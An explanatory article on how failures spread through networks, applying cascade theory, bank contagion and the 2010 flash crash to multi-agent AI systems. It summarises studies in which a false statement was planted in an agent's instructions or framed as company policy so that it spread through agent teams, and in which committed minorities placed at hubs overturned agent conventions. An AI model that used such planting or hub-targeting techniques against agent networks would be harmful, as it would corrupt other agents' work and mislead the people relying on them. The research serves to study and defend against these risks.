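# Network effects as a risk factor in multi-agent AI systems

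## How failures spread through banks, markets and power grids

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies network effects as one of seven risk factors in groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions and exchange messages with some independence. According to the paper, a small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, can greatly change how the whole group behaves. An agent that works as intended when its developer tests it alone may still contribute to serious harm once it is connected to other agents.

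As a risk factor, network effects are the ways problems spread through a network. Economists use the phrase differently, to mean that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, as the telephone did.

People studied how failures spread through networks long before AI agents existed, and Hammond and colleagues point to power cuts and market crashes as earlier cases. The vocabulary comes from network science. A network is a set of nodes (people, banks, power stations, agents) and the connections through which they affect each other. A node's degree is the number of connections it has, and a hub is a node with far more than most. Contagion occurs when one node's state causes a connected node to take the same state. A cascade is a chain of contagion that starts small and reaches many nodes.

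### Why a small change can matter so much

Suppose one node in a very large network picks up an error. It passes the error to 4 others, and each of them adopts it with probability 0.20. On average the first node therefore affects 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 others. That figure is the reproduction number, the average number of further nodes that one affected node goes on to affect. Those 0.8 nodes affect another 0.64 between them, then 0.512, and so on. Counting the first node, the average cascade has

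1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 nodes.

If the probability that a node adopts the error rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the reproduction number becomes 0.96 and the average cascade reaches 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 nodes. Increasing the probability by a fifth has made the average cascade five times as large. At 0.25 the reproduction number reaches 1 and the sum no longer has a finite value. Above 0.25 a cascade can grow without limit in theory, and in practice until it runs out of nodes to reach. A sudden change that occurs when a gradual one passes a threshold is called a phase transition.

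At a probability of 0.30, the reproduction number is 1.2, so cascades can take off, but only about 40% of them do and the rest die out by chance.

The example assumes that all nodes are identical and that no two of them share a contact, but neither is true of real networks. Shared contacts slow the spread of an error because some transmissions reach nodes that already have it. Hubs speed it up because they are more likely to catch the error and then pass it to more nodes. The figure 0.25 is therefore not a reliable estimate for a real system, though the finding that some threshold exists is much more robust.

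### Hubs, and networks that depend on each other

The damage a failure does also depends on which node fails. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was "scale-free", meaning most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many. The researchers deleted nodes and measured the average shortest path between those that remained.

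In the scale-free network, deleting 5% of the nodes at random did not change the path length, because a randomly chosen node nearly always has few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the even network, random and targeted deletion had much the same effect. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free network. Deleting a random 2.5% of its nodes had no effect on path length, while deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

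This experiment measures how well the surviving nodes can still reach each other after others are deleted. It doesn't model contagion, because deleting a node doesn't make its neighbours fail. A smaller illustration in the same paper, with 130 nodes, is more relevant to contagion. The five biggest hubs of the scale-free network linked directly to more than 60% of all nodes, compared with 27% for the top five in the even network. An error that gets into the scale-free network's hubs is one step from most of the network.

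*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power grid and the computer network that controls it. Each power station needs one computer, and each computer needs one power station. When some stations fail at random, the computers that rely on them stop. These losses disconnect some groups of nodes from the main body of their network, and the model counts those nodes as failed too. Stations that rely on the disconnected computers then shut down, which disconnects more computers, and failures keep passing between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

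For two coupled random networks with an average degree of 4, their formula predicts total collapse when about 39% of the stations fail at the start. A single network of the same kind keeps a main connected body until 75% of its nodes have failed, which is the one-in-four threshold from the worked example. That body shrinks smoothly towards nothing as nodes fail. In the coupled pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and essentially none do just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, draws the same contrast between gradual and abrupt breakdown.

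Hubs protect a single network against random failure, but coupling two networks reverses this effect. A hub in the power grid may depend on a computer with few connections, and it fails if that computer fails. In the paper's simulations, the coupled networks collapsed more easily when the number of connections varied more from node to node.

The model assumes that no node has a backup and that any group of nodes cut off from the rest fails, even if it could run by itself, as a town with its own generator can. These assumptions are harsh, and the percentages are specific to the model. But failures could plausibly spread back and forth between real infrastructure networks too, and a robustness test on one network could miss this completely.

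### Banks

In the grid model, a node either works or fails. Financial losses vary in size, and the links between institutions divide them up, which makes the effect of adding links much harder to predict.

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, studied organisations that own parts of one another. The value of organisation i is the value of its own assets plus its share in everyone else:

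V_i = Σ_k D_ik p_k + Σ_j C_ij V_j

Here p_k is the price of asset k, D_ik is the share of that asset that i holds, and C_ij is the fraction of organisation j that i owns. Values appear on both sides of the equation, so a fall in one price spreads through the whole network of holdings. This only distributes the loss, and a cascade also requires a threshold below which an organisation suddenly loses more value. For example, an airline that can't pay for fuel has to ground its planes, and then it loses bookings too.

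Suppose firm A owns 30% of firm B. B's assets lose 10, which pushes B below its threshold and costs it another 20. A therefore loses 9 instead of 3. If that loss pushes A below its own threshold, a second wave of failures begins, and perhaps a third after it.

The economists then varied diversification, which is how many counterparties each organisation has, and integration, which is how much of each organisation the others own in total. Intermediate levels of diversification are dangerous because the network is connected but each organisation still depends heavily on a few others. With very little diversification, the network is in separate pieces and a cascade soon stops, while with a lot of it, no single failure hurts any organisation badly enough to matter. Greater integration lets failures travel, but it also makes an organisation less dependent on its own investments and so less likely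 to fail first.

In a 2012 draft of the paper, Elliott and colleagues show that any fairly priced swap involving the weakest organisation makes it more likely to fail at some asset prices close to the current ones. A regulator therefore can't make a first failure less likely at all nearby prices just by rearranging holdings, and would need a bailout to do so.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, asked which pattern of lending between banks best withstands a shock. The banks in their model owe money to one another and to outsiders, such as depositors, who have first claim. After paying the outsiders, a healthy bank has a small surplus. When one bank suffers a loss, the best pattern depends on whether that loss is larger or smaller than all the banks' surpluses combined.

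Suppose ten banks each have a surplus of 5 and each owe the other banks more than 50 in total. One bank loses 42. Its surplus covers 5, so it pays its creditors 37 less than it owes. If every bank owes the other nine equally (a "complete" network), each of the nine loses about 4.1 and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes only one neighbour, that neighbour loses the whole 37, covers 5 and passes on 32. The losses continue around the ring until eight banks have failed, including the first.

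If the loss is 60, each of the nine creditors in the complete network loses more than its surplus of 5, and they all fail.

| Pattern of lending | Banks that fail after a loss of 42 | Banks that fail after a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 8 | 10 |
| Complete | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

The separate groups of banks do worse than the complete network after the smaller loss. They do better after the larger one because losses can't spread from one group to another, and the failed banks' depositors and other outside creditors bear the rest. Dense links therefore absorb small shocks but spread large ones, so a system's survival of many small shocks is little evidence of how it would handle a large one.

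Acemoglu and colleagues stress that a network's role in contagion depends on the kind of interaction its links carry, so these results may not extend beyond finance. Dense lending helps with small losses because nine creditors each take a ninth of the loss. But when a false statement is sent to nine recipients, each gets all of it, so extra links raise the reproduction number unless the recipients use those links to check what they receive.

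### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their account at length.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The program that handled the sale targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

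High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, and arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. High-frequency traders don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell as well. The fund's program placed more sell orders as trading volume rose, according to CNNMoney's (2010) report on the regulators' findings.

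Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which called this a "hot potato" effect. Many of the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly, so a program that looked only at volume would have overestimated how much more selling the market could absorb.

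By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23. Some individual securities kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

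Much of the public blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 of those accounts as high-frequency traders. They compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second, and found that the relationship was statistically much the same during the crash as on the three days before. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so it could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause it sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further.

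In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", because they sold to the last available buyers before slower traders could. The journal version reports that the traders' pattern of trading did not change, and it reports the sale of the 2,000 contracts, but it draws no causal conclusions from its comparison of holdings and prices, since each affects the other. It seems likely that high-frequency traders made the crash worse, but this is less firmly established than the finding that they behaved as usual. That finding is arguably more worrying, because testing any of their programs on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing odd.

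### Passing on a loss, or reacting to the same signal

The flash crash spread mostly through a different mechanism from the bank failures. In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues, a loss travels along a particular debt or shareholding, so removing that link stops the loss unless it has another route. On 6 May, most traders were watching the same prices and volumes rather than passing losses to one another under a contract, and many drew the same conclusion at about the same time. The regulators' report, in an extract reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), notes that one participant's withdrawal may hardly affect a market, while many withdrawals at once can set off a liquidity crisis, a sudden shortage of people willing to trade.

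The distinction between losses that spread along links and shared reactions isn't perfectly clear. Arbitrage linked futures to shares, and the whole crash could count as a network event if the market price were treated as a hub connected to every trader. But the timing differs, because a loss that moves along links shows up at one node, then at its neighbours, then at theirs, whereas a shared reaction appears in many places at once.

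Losses that spread from bank to bank call for different remedies than failures that occur because many programs react in the same way. Splitting banks into separate groups can stop a loss from spreading, but it doesn't help when a thousand trading programs would each make the same decision on seeing the same number. In that case, it helps if the programs follow different rules or if somebody can briefly halt the market. AI agents can have this second problem even if they never exchange messages. If they share a model, training data or a supplier, one flaw can make them all fail together, which is known as correlated failure.

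## The 2025 report's argument about networks of AI agents

Hammond and colleagues count both failures that spread along connections and flaws that many agents share as network effects. Their broad definition covers the consequences of how individual nodes, their connections and the overall pattern of those connections relate to the behaviour of the whole network.

### Network effects among the other risks

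The paper first divides failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Network effects are one of seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The other six are information asymmetries (some agents know things that others don't), selection pressures (training or competition favours harmful behaviour), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security (new openings for attackers).

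Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. For example, they list the 2010 flash crash under both network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under none of the three failure modes. This is reasonable, because an error can spread among agents whose goals don't clash and who are coordinating well. The network effects category is therefore more useful for studying how a failure spread than for counting failures.

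### Why replacing people with agents changes a network

Hammond and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to change as AI agents take over roles from people. Anyone can copy a software agent quickly, so networks can become much larger. Agents send information and act faster than people. They are also general-purpose, so each may connect to far more partners.

These changes affect a cascade in different ways. If each agent has 6 contacts instead of the 4 in the earlier worked example, and each contact still adopts the error with probability 0.20, the reproduction number rises from 0.8 to 1.2, above the threshold of 1. Making the network ten times larger while keeping 4 contacts per agent leaves the reproduction number at 0.8 and the average cascade at 5 nodes. Above the threshold, though, an error can reach more agents in a larger network. Faster messaging gives people less time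 to intervene, but doesn't by itself change how many agents an error reaches. Ten steps take ten days if each person forwards a message once a day, and under two minutes if each agent takes ten seconds.

Agents might also check messages more carefully than people do, which would lower the probability. The paper doesn't estimate either quantity, so its argument shows that the risk could rise but not by how much. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the paper, that most of the dynamics the paper describes "have not yet emerged".

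### Error propagation

The first of the paper's three examples of network effects is error propagation. Both information and goals can change as agents pass them on. For example, a manager might ask an agent to cut the company's storage costs without deleting anything customers might need. The agent tells a second one to cut storage costs, and the second tells a third to delete files that nobody has opened for a year. Each instruction is a plausible way to carry out the one before, but the third agent was never told to keep what customers might need. It could follow its instruction exactly and still delete customer records. An agent can often check a doubtful fact against another source, but to check its goal it would need the original request, which it may not have access to.

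Attackers can introduce errors deliberately too, and Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which harmful instructions spread from one AI agent to others.

The report includes its own small experiment, Case Study 7, to show that ordinary rewriting can damage information. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5, an older model, then rewrote each article repeatedly with different style instructions, such as writing for teenagers or using a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a new instance of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

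If every rewrite preserves the same fraction r of the correct answers, then

0.96 × r⁸ = 0.60, so r = (0.60/0.96)^(1/8) ≈ 0.94.

A loss of 6% might escape notice in a single rewrite, but eight of them remove more than a third of the correct answers.

The style instructions probably account for a good part of this. Someone who rewrites a news story for teenagers, or as comedy, may reasonably drop a budget figure or the name of a committee. The published curve averages over all the articles and doesn't separate deliberate trimming from mistakes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model preserved more facts in repeated translation when its instructions were stricter. But the models in that study also lost facts steadily over 100 rounds of rephrasing, despite instructions to keep the full meaning, so style can't be the whole explanation.

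Case Study 7 also can't distinguish a missing fact from a false one. A rewrite that omits the year of an event produces a wrong answer, as does one that gives the wrong year. The case study's title refers to spreading "falsities and bias", but the questions tested only whether facts survived and didn't measure bias.

Both models were old by 2026. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that the best models they tested corrupted about 25% of a document's content over 20 editing steps, or about 1.4% per step. The tasks are too different for a close comparison with the 6% in Case Study 7, but newer models seem to lose less at each step, and the losses still accumulate over repeated edits.

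Projecting the 94% figure far along a chain would also be a mistake. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, relayed a short news article through a chain of 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Of the 26 details they tracked, about 9 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. If 94% of the details survived each step, about 8 would be left after 20 steps, which is close to what they found, but essentially none would be left after 100.

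The main limitation of Case Study 7 as evidence about networks is that each article went through a single chain of rewrites. Each version had one successor, so the reproduction number couldn't exceed 1, and no agent compared two versions of a story. The experiment measures how information decays along one path, not how many agents an error would reach.

### Network rewiring

Network rewiring is a change in a network's connections. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may come to interact more with each other than with people, because other AI systems are more available, respond faster, cost less or are easier to work with, or because of bias. They mention an online forum where bots meant to improve the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the human members. If new connections go mostly to nodes that already have many (preferential attachment), some AI systems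 could become hubs without anyone having planned it.

Gradual changes to a network's links can suddenly increase how far a problem can spread. Suppose a large number of firms trade through randomly placed links, with an average of 0.9 links per firm. They form small separate clusters, and the average firm's cluster contains 10 firms. If cheap AI negotiators raise the average to 1.2 links, about 31% of all the firms end up in one connected cluster, and a problem that could reach about 10 firms before might now spread throughout that cluster. A developer could cause a similar jump with one update that happened to connect or disconnect many of the agents that rely on its model.

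Some of the evidence that AI systems favour each other comes from Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*. They had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, such as a product or a research paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models mostly chose the model-written description, and did so more often than human judges.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results for five models, which made 21,828 valid choices in total. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models showed no detectable preference for their own text. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected a true preference of 5 points.

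If each model favoured its own text, agents might form a separate cluster for each model, whereas a shared preference would steer them all towards the same sellers. But the models were choosing between texts, so a human seller who used a model to write the advertisement would presumably get the same advantage. The results are therefore only weak evidence that agents will choose AI partners, and neither analysis tracked whether a network's connections changed over time.

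### Many agents, few models

The third instance is homogeneity. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt for many purposes. Few companies can afford to train a leading one, so Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents. Those agents may then share biases and security flaws. Even models from different developers may share faults, because their training data overlaps and may include text that other models generated.

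If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, their failures could be independent, or a shared fault could make them all fail at once.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail together | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same, and in a short test the agents with the shared fault would probably look more reliable, since nothing goes wrong 99% of the time. Whether they are worse depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure costs $1,000 regardless of the others, the long-run cost is equal. If the agents are supposed to cover for each other, the shared fault is much worse. When three agents vote on whether to approve a payment and each errs independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 payments. With a shared fault, it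 is wrong once in 100. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this loss of redundancy "monoculture collapse".

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how often agents get the same forecasting questions wrong. If n agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

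n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For agents running the same model the correlation was 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents running different models it was 0.40, and ten were worth about 2.2. Mixing models helped, but much less than one might hope.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

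*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exception was Chinese developers, which run their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between providers, which helps in an outage but helps less against a flaw that nobody has noticed. The index supports the expectation that many agents would rely on few models, but it can't show what share of the agents in use would fail together, because it counts products rather than users and each family contains several versions.

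Homogeneity fits the definition of a network effect if the shared model counts as a node connected to every agent built on it. A map of the messages between agents would not show that node. In the mathematical models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), how agents are grouped affects contagion, but the shared risk falls only if someone prevents the fault or removes the common dependence.

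### How far the comparison with banks holds

The theory of bank failures is much more developed than anything on AI agents, but some of its conclusions don't apply to agents. A bank that has lent money to a failed bank takes a loss under the contract, whatever it believes, while an agent that receives a false message can ask for evidence, compare the message with other sources or ignore it.

This advantage depends on what the agent can see. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, points out that a bank can't control the other risks its counterparty takes and may not even be able to assess them. An agent that receives only a summary of a document is in much the same position.

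Copying makes the agents more vulnerable, because each recipient gets the whole message, whereas creditors divide a loss between them. If every agent forwards a false message to nine new recipients and they all believe it, the message reaches 9 agents, then another 81, then another 729.

Checking can offset copying, but it has to be better when agents have more connections. If each agent forwards what it accepts to k others, the reproduction number stays below 1 only if recipients reject more than 1 − 1/k of false messages. That threshold is 75% for 4 recipients, 89% for 9 and 99% for 100. Checking that is adequate in a sparse network could therefore fail badly in a dense one.

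Bank runs may be a closer match than defaults. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) distinguishes direct contagion, such as losses from a default, from self-fulfilling beliefs. For example, investors who think a bank is in trouble may call in their loans and so cause the trouble. A depositor can doubt a rumour and still sensibly withdraw, because other depositors may believe it. Most messages between agents don't work this way. A broken program stays broken even if a hundred agents report that it passed its tests. Agents that trade are an exception, because a belief they share can move the price.

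When agents share a model, checking is less reliable than the average rejection rate suggests. If a false message goes to nine recipients and each has a 90% chance of rejecting it, the reproduction number is 0.9, so false messages should die out. That calculation assumes every false message is about equally likely to fool an agent. If all the agents run the same model, one false message in ten might fool them all while the other nine fool none. The average rejection rate would still be 90%, but the message that gets through would have a reproduction number of 9.

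## Experiments on how errors and conventions spread among AI agents

Whether a false message dies out depends largely on how often agents believe it when they receive it. Measurements of this rate in working teams of agents vary widely with how the error enters and what else the agents can see.

### An error planted in one agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of three or four agents and counted how many agents adopted it. They wrote the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the first agent's standing instructions. An agent counted as adopting the error if its output repeated or depended on the notice without rejecting it.

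One experiment tracked how an error spread through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in a chain, and the error advanced one agent at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a manager agent directs the workers, and the error reached the workers once the manager had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read one shared conversation, and the error spread through the team within about three messages. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the six frameworks, while in LangChain an average of 89.2% had. Having some agents review or test the others' work didn't reliably stop the error.

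The researchers' model of this process starts from exposure. Let β be the chance that a neighbour that has adopted the error convinces an agent in one round, and s_j the probability that neighbour j has adopted it. The chance that at least one neighbour convinces the agent is then

1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j)

Suppose an agent has three neighbours, and each convinces it of an error with probability β s_j = 0.3. The agent avoids the error only if all three fail, which has probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, so it adopts the error with probability 0.66. With ten such neighbours, that probability is 0.97.

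This calculation treats the neighbours' attempts as independent. Three copies of one model might pass on the error in almost the same words, and an agent that rejects it once would probably reject it again. If the three attempts always succeeded or failed together, the probability would stay at 0.3.

The formula matched the observed curves closely, but this is weak support. For each topology (the pattern of who is connected to whom), the researchers fitted two parameters to four points on a curve. The tests used teams of five agents that passed on a random codeword rather than a false claim. The researchers also derived a threshold for early growth, β × ρ > δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the error and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections. ρ is higher when messages can circulate among many agents. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth,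 yet the error reached nearly every agent in the chains. Such a threshold is more useful for large networks with loops than for a team of four.

### Does a planted error behave like a natural one?

Models are trained to follow their instructions, so an agent has little reason to doubt a notice that appears in them. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put a false claim into an ordinary message instead. Stated plainly, the claim rarely reached the team's final output, except with MetaGPT on multi-step maths problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When they presented it as something like company policy, it reached the final output in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the figure was between 32% and 52%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test counted contaminated final outputs rather than agents, but they suggest that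 the near-total spread in the first experiment owed a lot to the authority of the source.

The researchers also report that a later correction leaves more contaminated work behind. They counted the contaminated work that agents produced before the correction, so this result is true almost by definition and doesn't show that agents become harder to correct.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models make without being prompted to. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire, and scored each response from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Of the claims they followed from one agent to the next, later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% and made 7.3% worse.

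The order of the models weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that agents correct one another. GPT-5.3 seems to have gone first in every chain and Llama 3 70B third, because each model's overall average is identical to the average for that position. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 regardless of what it reads first, so a chain in the opposite order might have got worse. Factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and the researchers found that some of the improvement came from deleting claims rather than fixing them. Still, if planted errors were typical, one would expect errors to build up along the chain, and they didn't in these short chains.

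### How agents resist errors

An agent can resist an error more easily if it has something to check the error against. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on the same questions with and without an inserted error. They used three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh. When they put a factual error into material that all the agents read, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

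This is probably because the other agents still had the correct material. In Xie and colleagues' first experiment, the workers may have had nothing that contradicted the notice about the data source. If so, the two results are compatible, and a wrong document in a shared folder is more dangerous than one sent to a single agent.

The loss of accuracy also depended on how the team was organised. When every agent using the 14-billion-parameter model saw an error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that sent its work back for revision. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 percentage points, though it also had more correct answers to lose.

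Yu and colleagues then tried to use measurements of each agent to predict how far an error would spread. Their model, REPA, estimates how much an error changes what an agent reads, and how much that change alters what the agent writes. For example, if an error changes an agent's input by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent passes on 40% of any change, its output changes by 0.2. If the next agent receives that change in full and passes on half of it, its output changes by 0.1.

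REPA, which combines these estimates along the team's actual connections, ranked the set-ups well. Its predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a formula that went straight from the initial error to the final answer. REPA predicted the size of the effect less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than the simpler formula's 0.25 to 0.26. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of questions the researchers assembled from ten subject areas and question collections, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

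One weakness is that the AI model that scored the changes for these predictions also received information about the inserted error, with instructions to ignore it. Even so, the result supports the fairly intuitive conclusion that a map of which agents send messages to which isn't enough to predict how far an error will spread, because an error can spread or stop along the same connections depending on how the agents respond.

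### Hubs and conventions in large populations

Even in small teams, where an error starts affects how widely it spreads. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the manager of a LangGraph team, the adoption rate was 100%, compared with 9.7% when they planted it in a worker. In CrewAI, the rates were 100% and 15.9%. But a team of four has only one possible hub, so these results can't show how an unevenly connected network of thousands of agents would behave.

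Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing the naming game, in which two connected agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" and "short". Both gain points if they match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and gets no reward for agreement across the population.

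Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so the researchers used tables from an earlier study listing how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory (1,365 of them, by the paper's formula). The tables came from four models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all of them old by late 2026. Pairing each model with eleven word pairs gave 44 combinations.

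The researchers placed the agents on four networks. In the first, any agent could meet any other. In the second, every agent had exactly four connections. In the third, connections were spread nearly evenly, averaging 4.8 per agent. In the fourth, they were spread unevenly, averaging 8.6 per agent, with a few hubs that had up to 100.

Topology usually didn't change which word won. In 42 of the 44 combinations the agents always reached agreement, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network and at every population size. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in at least 95% of runs. When each agent had four connections, "he" won 71% of runs among 1,000 agents and all runs among 100,000. City St George's, the London university where some of the researchers work, described a similar effect of size in their earlier study, in which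 outcomes were random in small groups but nearly certain in large ones. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore miss an outcome that is almost guaranteed in a much larger population.

The other two combinations both involve Llama, whose agents never reached agreement on two word pairs when any agent could meet any other. For one of the pairs, "young" and "old", they always agreed when connected in either of the two more even networks. They no longer did so when the researchers reshuffled the connections before every interaction, so the agreement depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

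Topology had a clearer effect on speed. For three of the models, agents agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each had four connections, where agreement took up to 12 times as long. Llama broke this pattern on eight word pairs and reversed it on three.

### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a word that the population had already settled on. They added a committed minority, a group of agents that always use the other word. They measured the critical mass, the smallest such group that overturns what the rest do, as the share needed to succeed in half of the runs. All these tests used 10,000 agents.

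On the uneven network, the median critical mass was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Hubs seem to have more influence mainly because they interact more often. Under the paper's main rule, each interaction uses a randomly chosen connection, so an agent with ten times as many connections as another interacts ten times as often. The last column of the table, calculated from the degrees in the paper, gives the committed agents' share of all places in interactions, counting two places per interaction.

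| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of places in interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Uneven | Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Uneven | Fewest connections | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | about 13% |
| Nearly even | Fewest connections | 15.4% | about 13% |

The number of agents needed varies thirteenfold on the uneven network, but their share of the interactions hardly varies. These figures are medians over many word pairs and models, so the shares match only approximately. If this pattern holds more generally, a hub is dangerous because it takes part in many interactions, and an agent with many connections that it seldom uses would be much less dangerous.

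In every condition, apart from ties, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was smallest when they were placed at the network's hubs and largest when they were placed at its edges. The overall structure of the network had a less consistent effect. With committed agents placed at random, overturning Phi-4's preferred words took 12.8% of agents when each agent had four connections and 28.8% when any agent could meet any other. For Llama's preferred words, it took more in the sparser network, 30.7% compared with 23.7%. Conventions were easier to overturn in sparser networks, as expected, in only five of the eight cases.

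The choice of model mattered at least as much. When each agent had four connections, the figure for preferred words ranged from 12.2% for GPT-4o to 42.2% for QwQ. Some of Llama's conventions collapsed without any committed agents.

The naming game also leaves out most of what might help agents resist influence. Neither word is correct, so agents have no evidence to check, and they can't recognise a partner or notice that it never switches words. The results are more relevant to conventions, such as which file format to use, than to false claims.

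### Do real networks of agents have hubs?

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes received per account, where 0 means every account has the same amount and 1 means a single account has everything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

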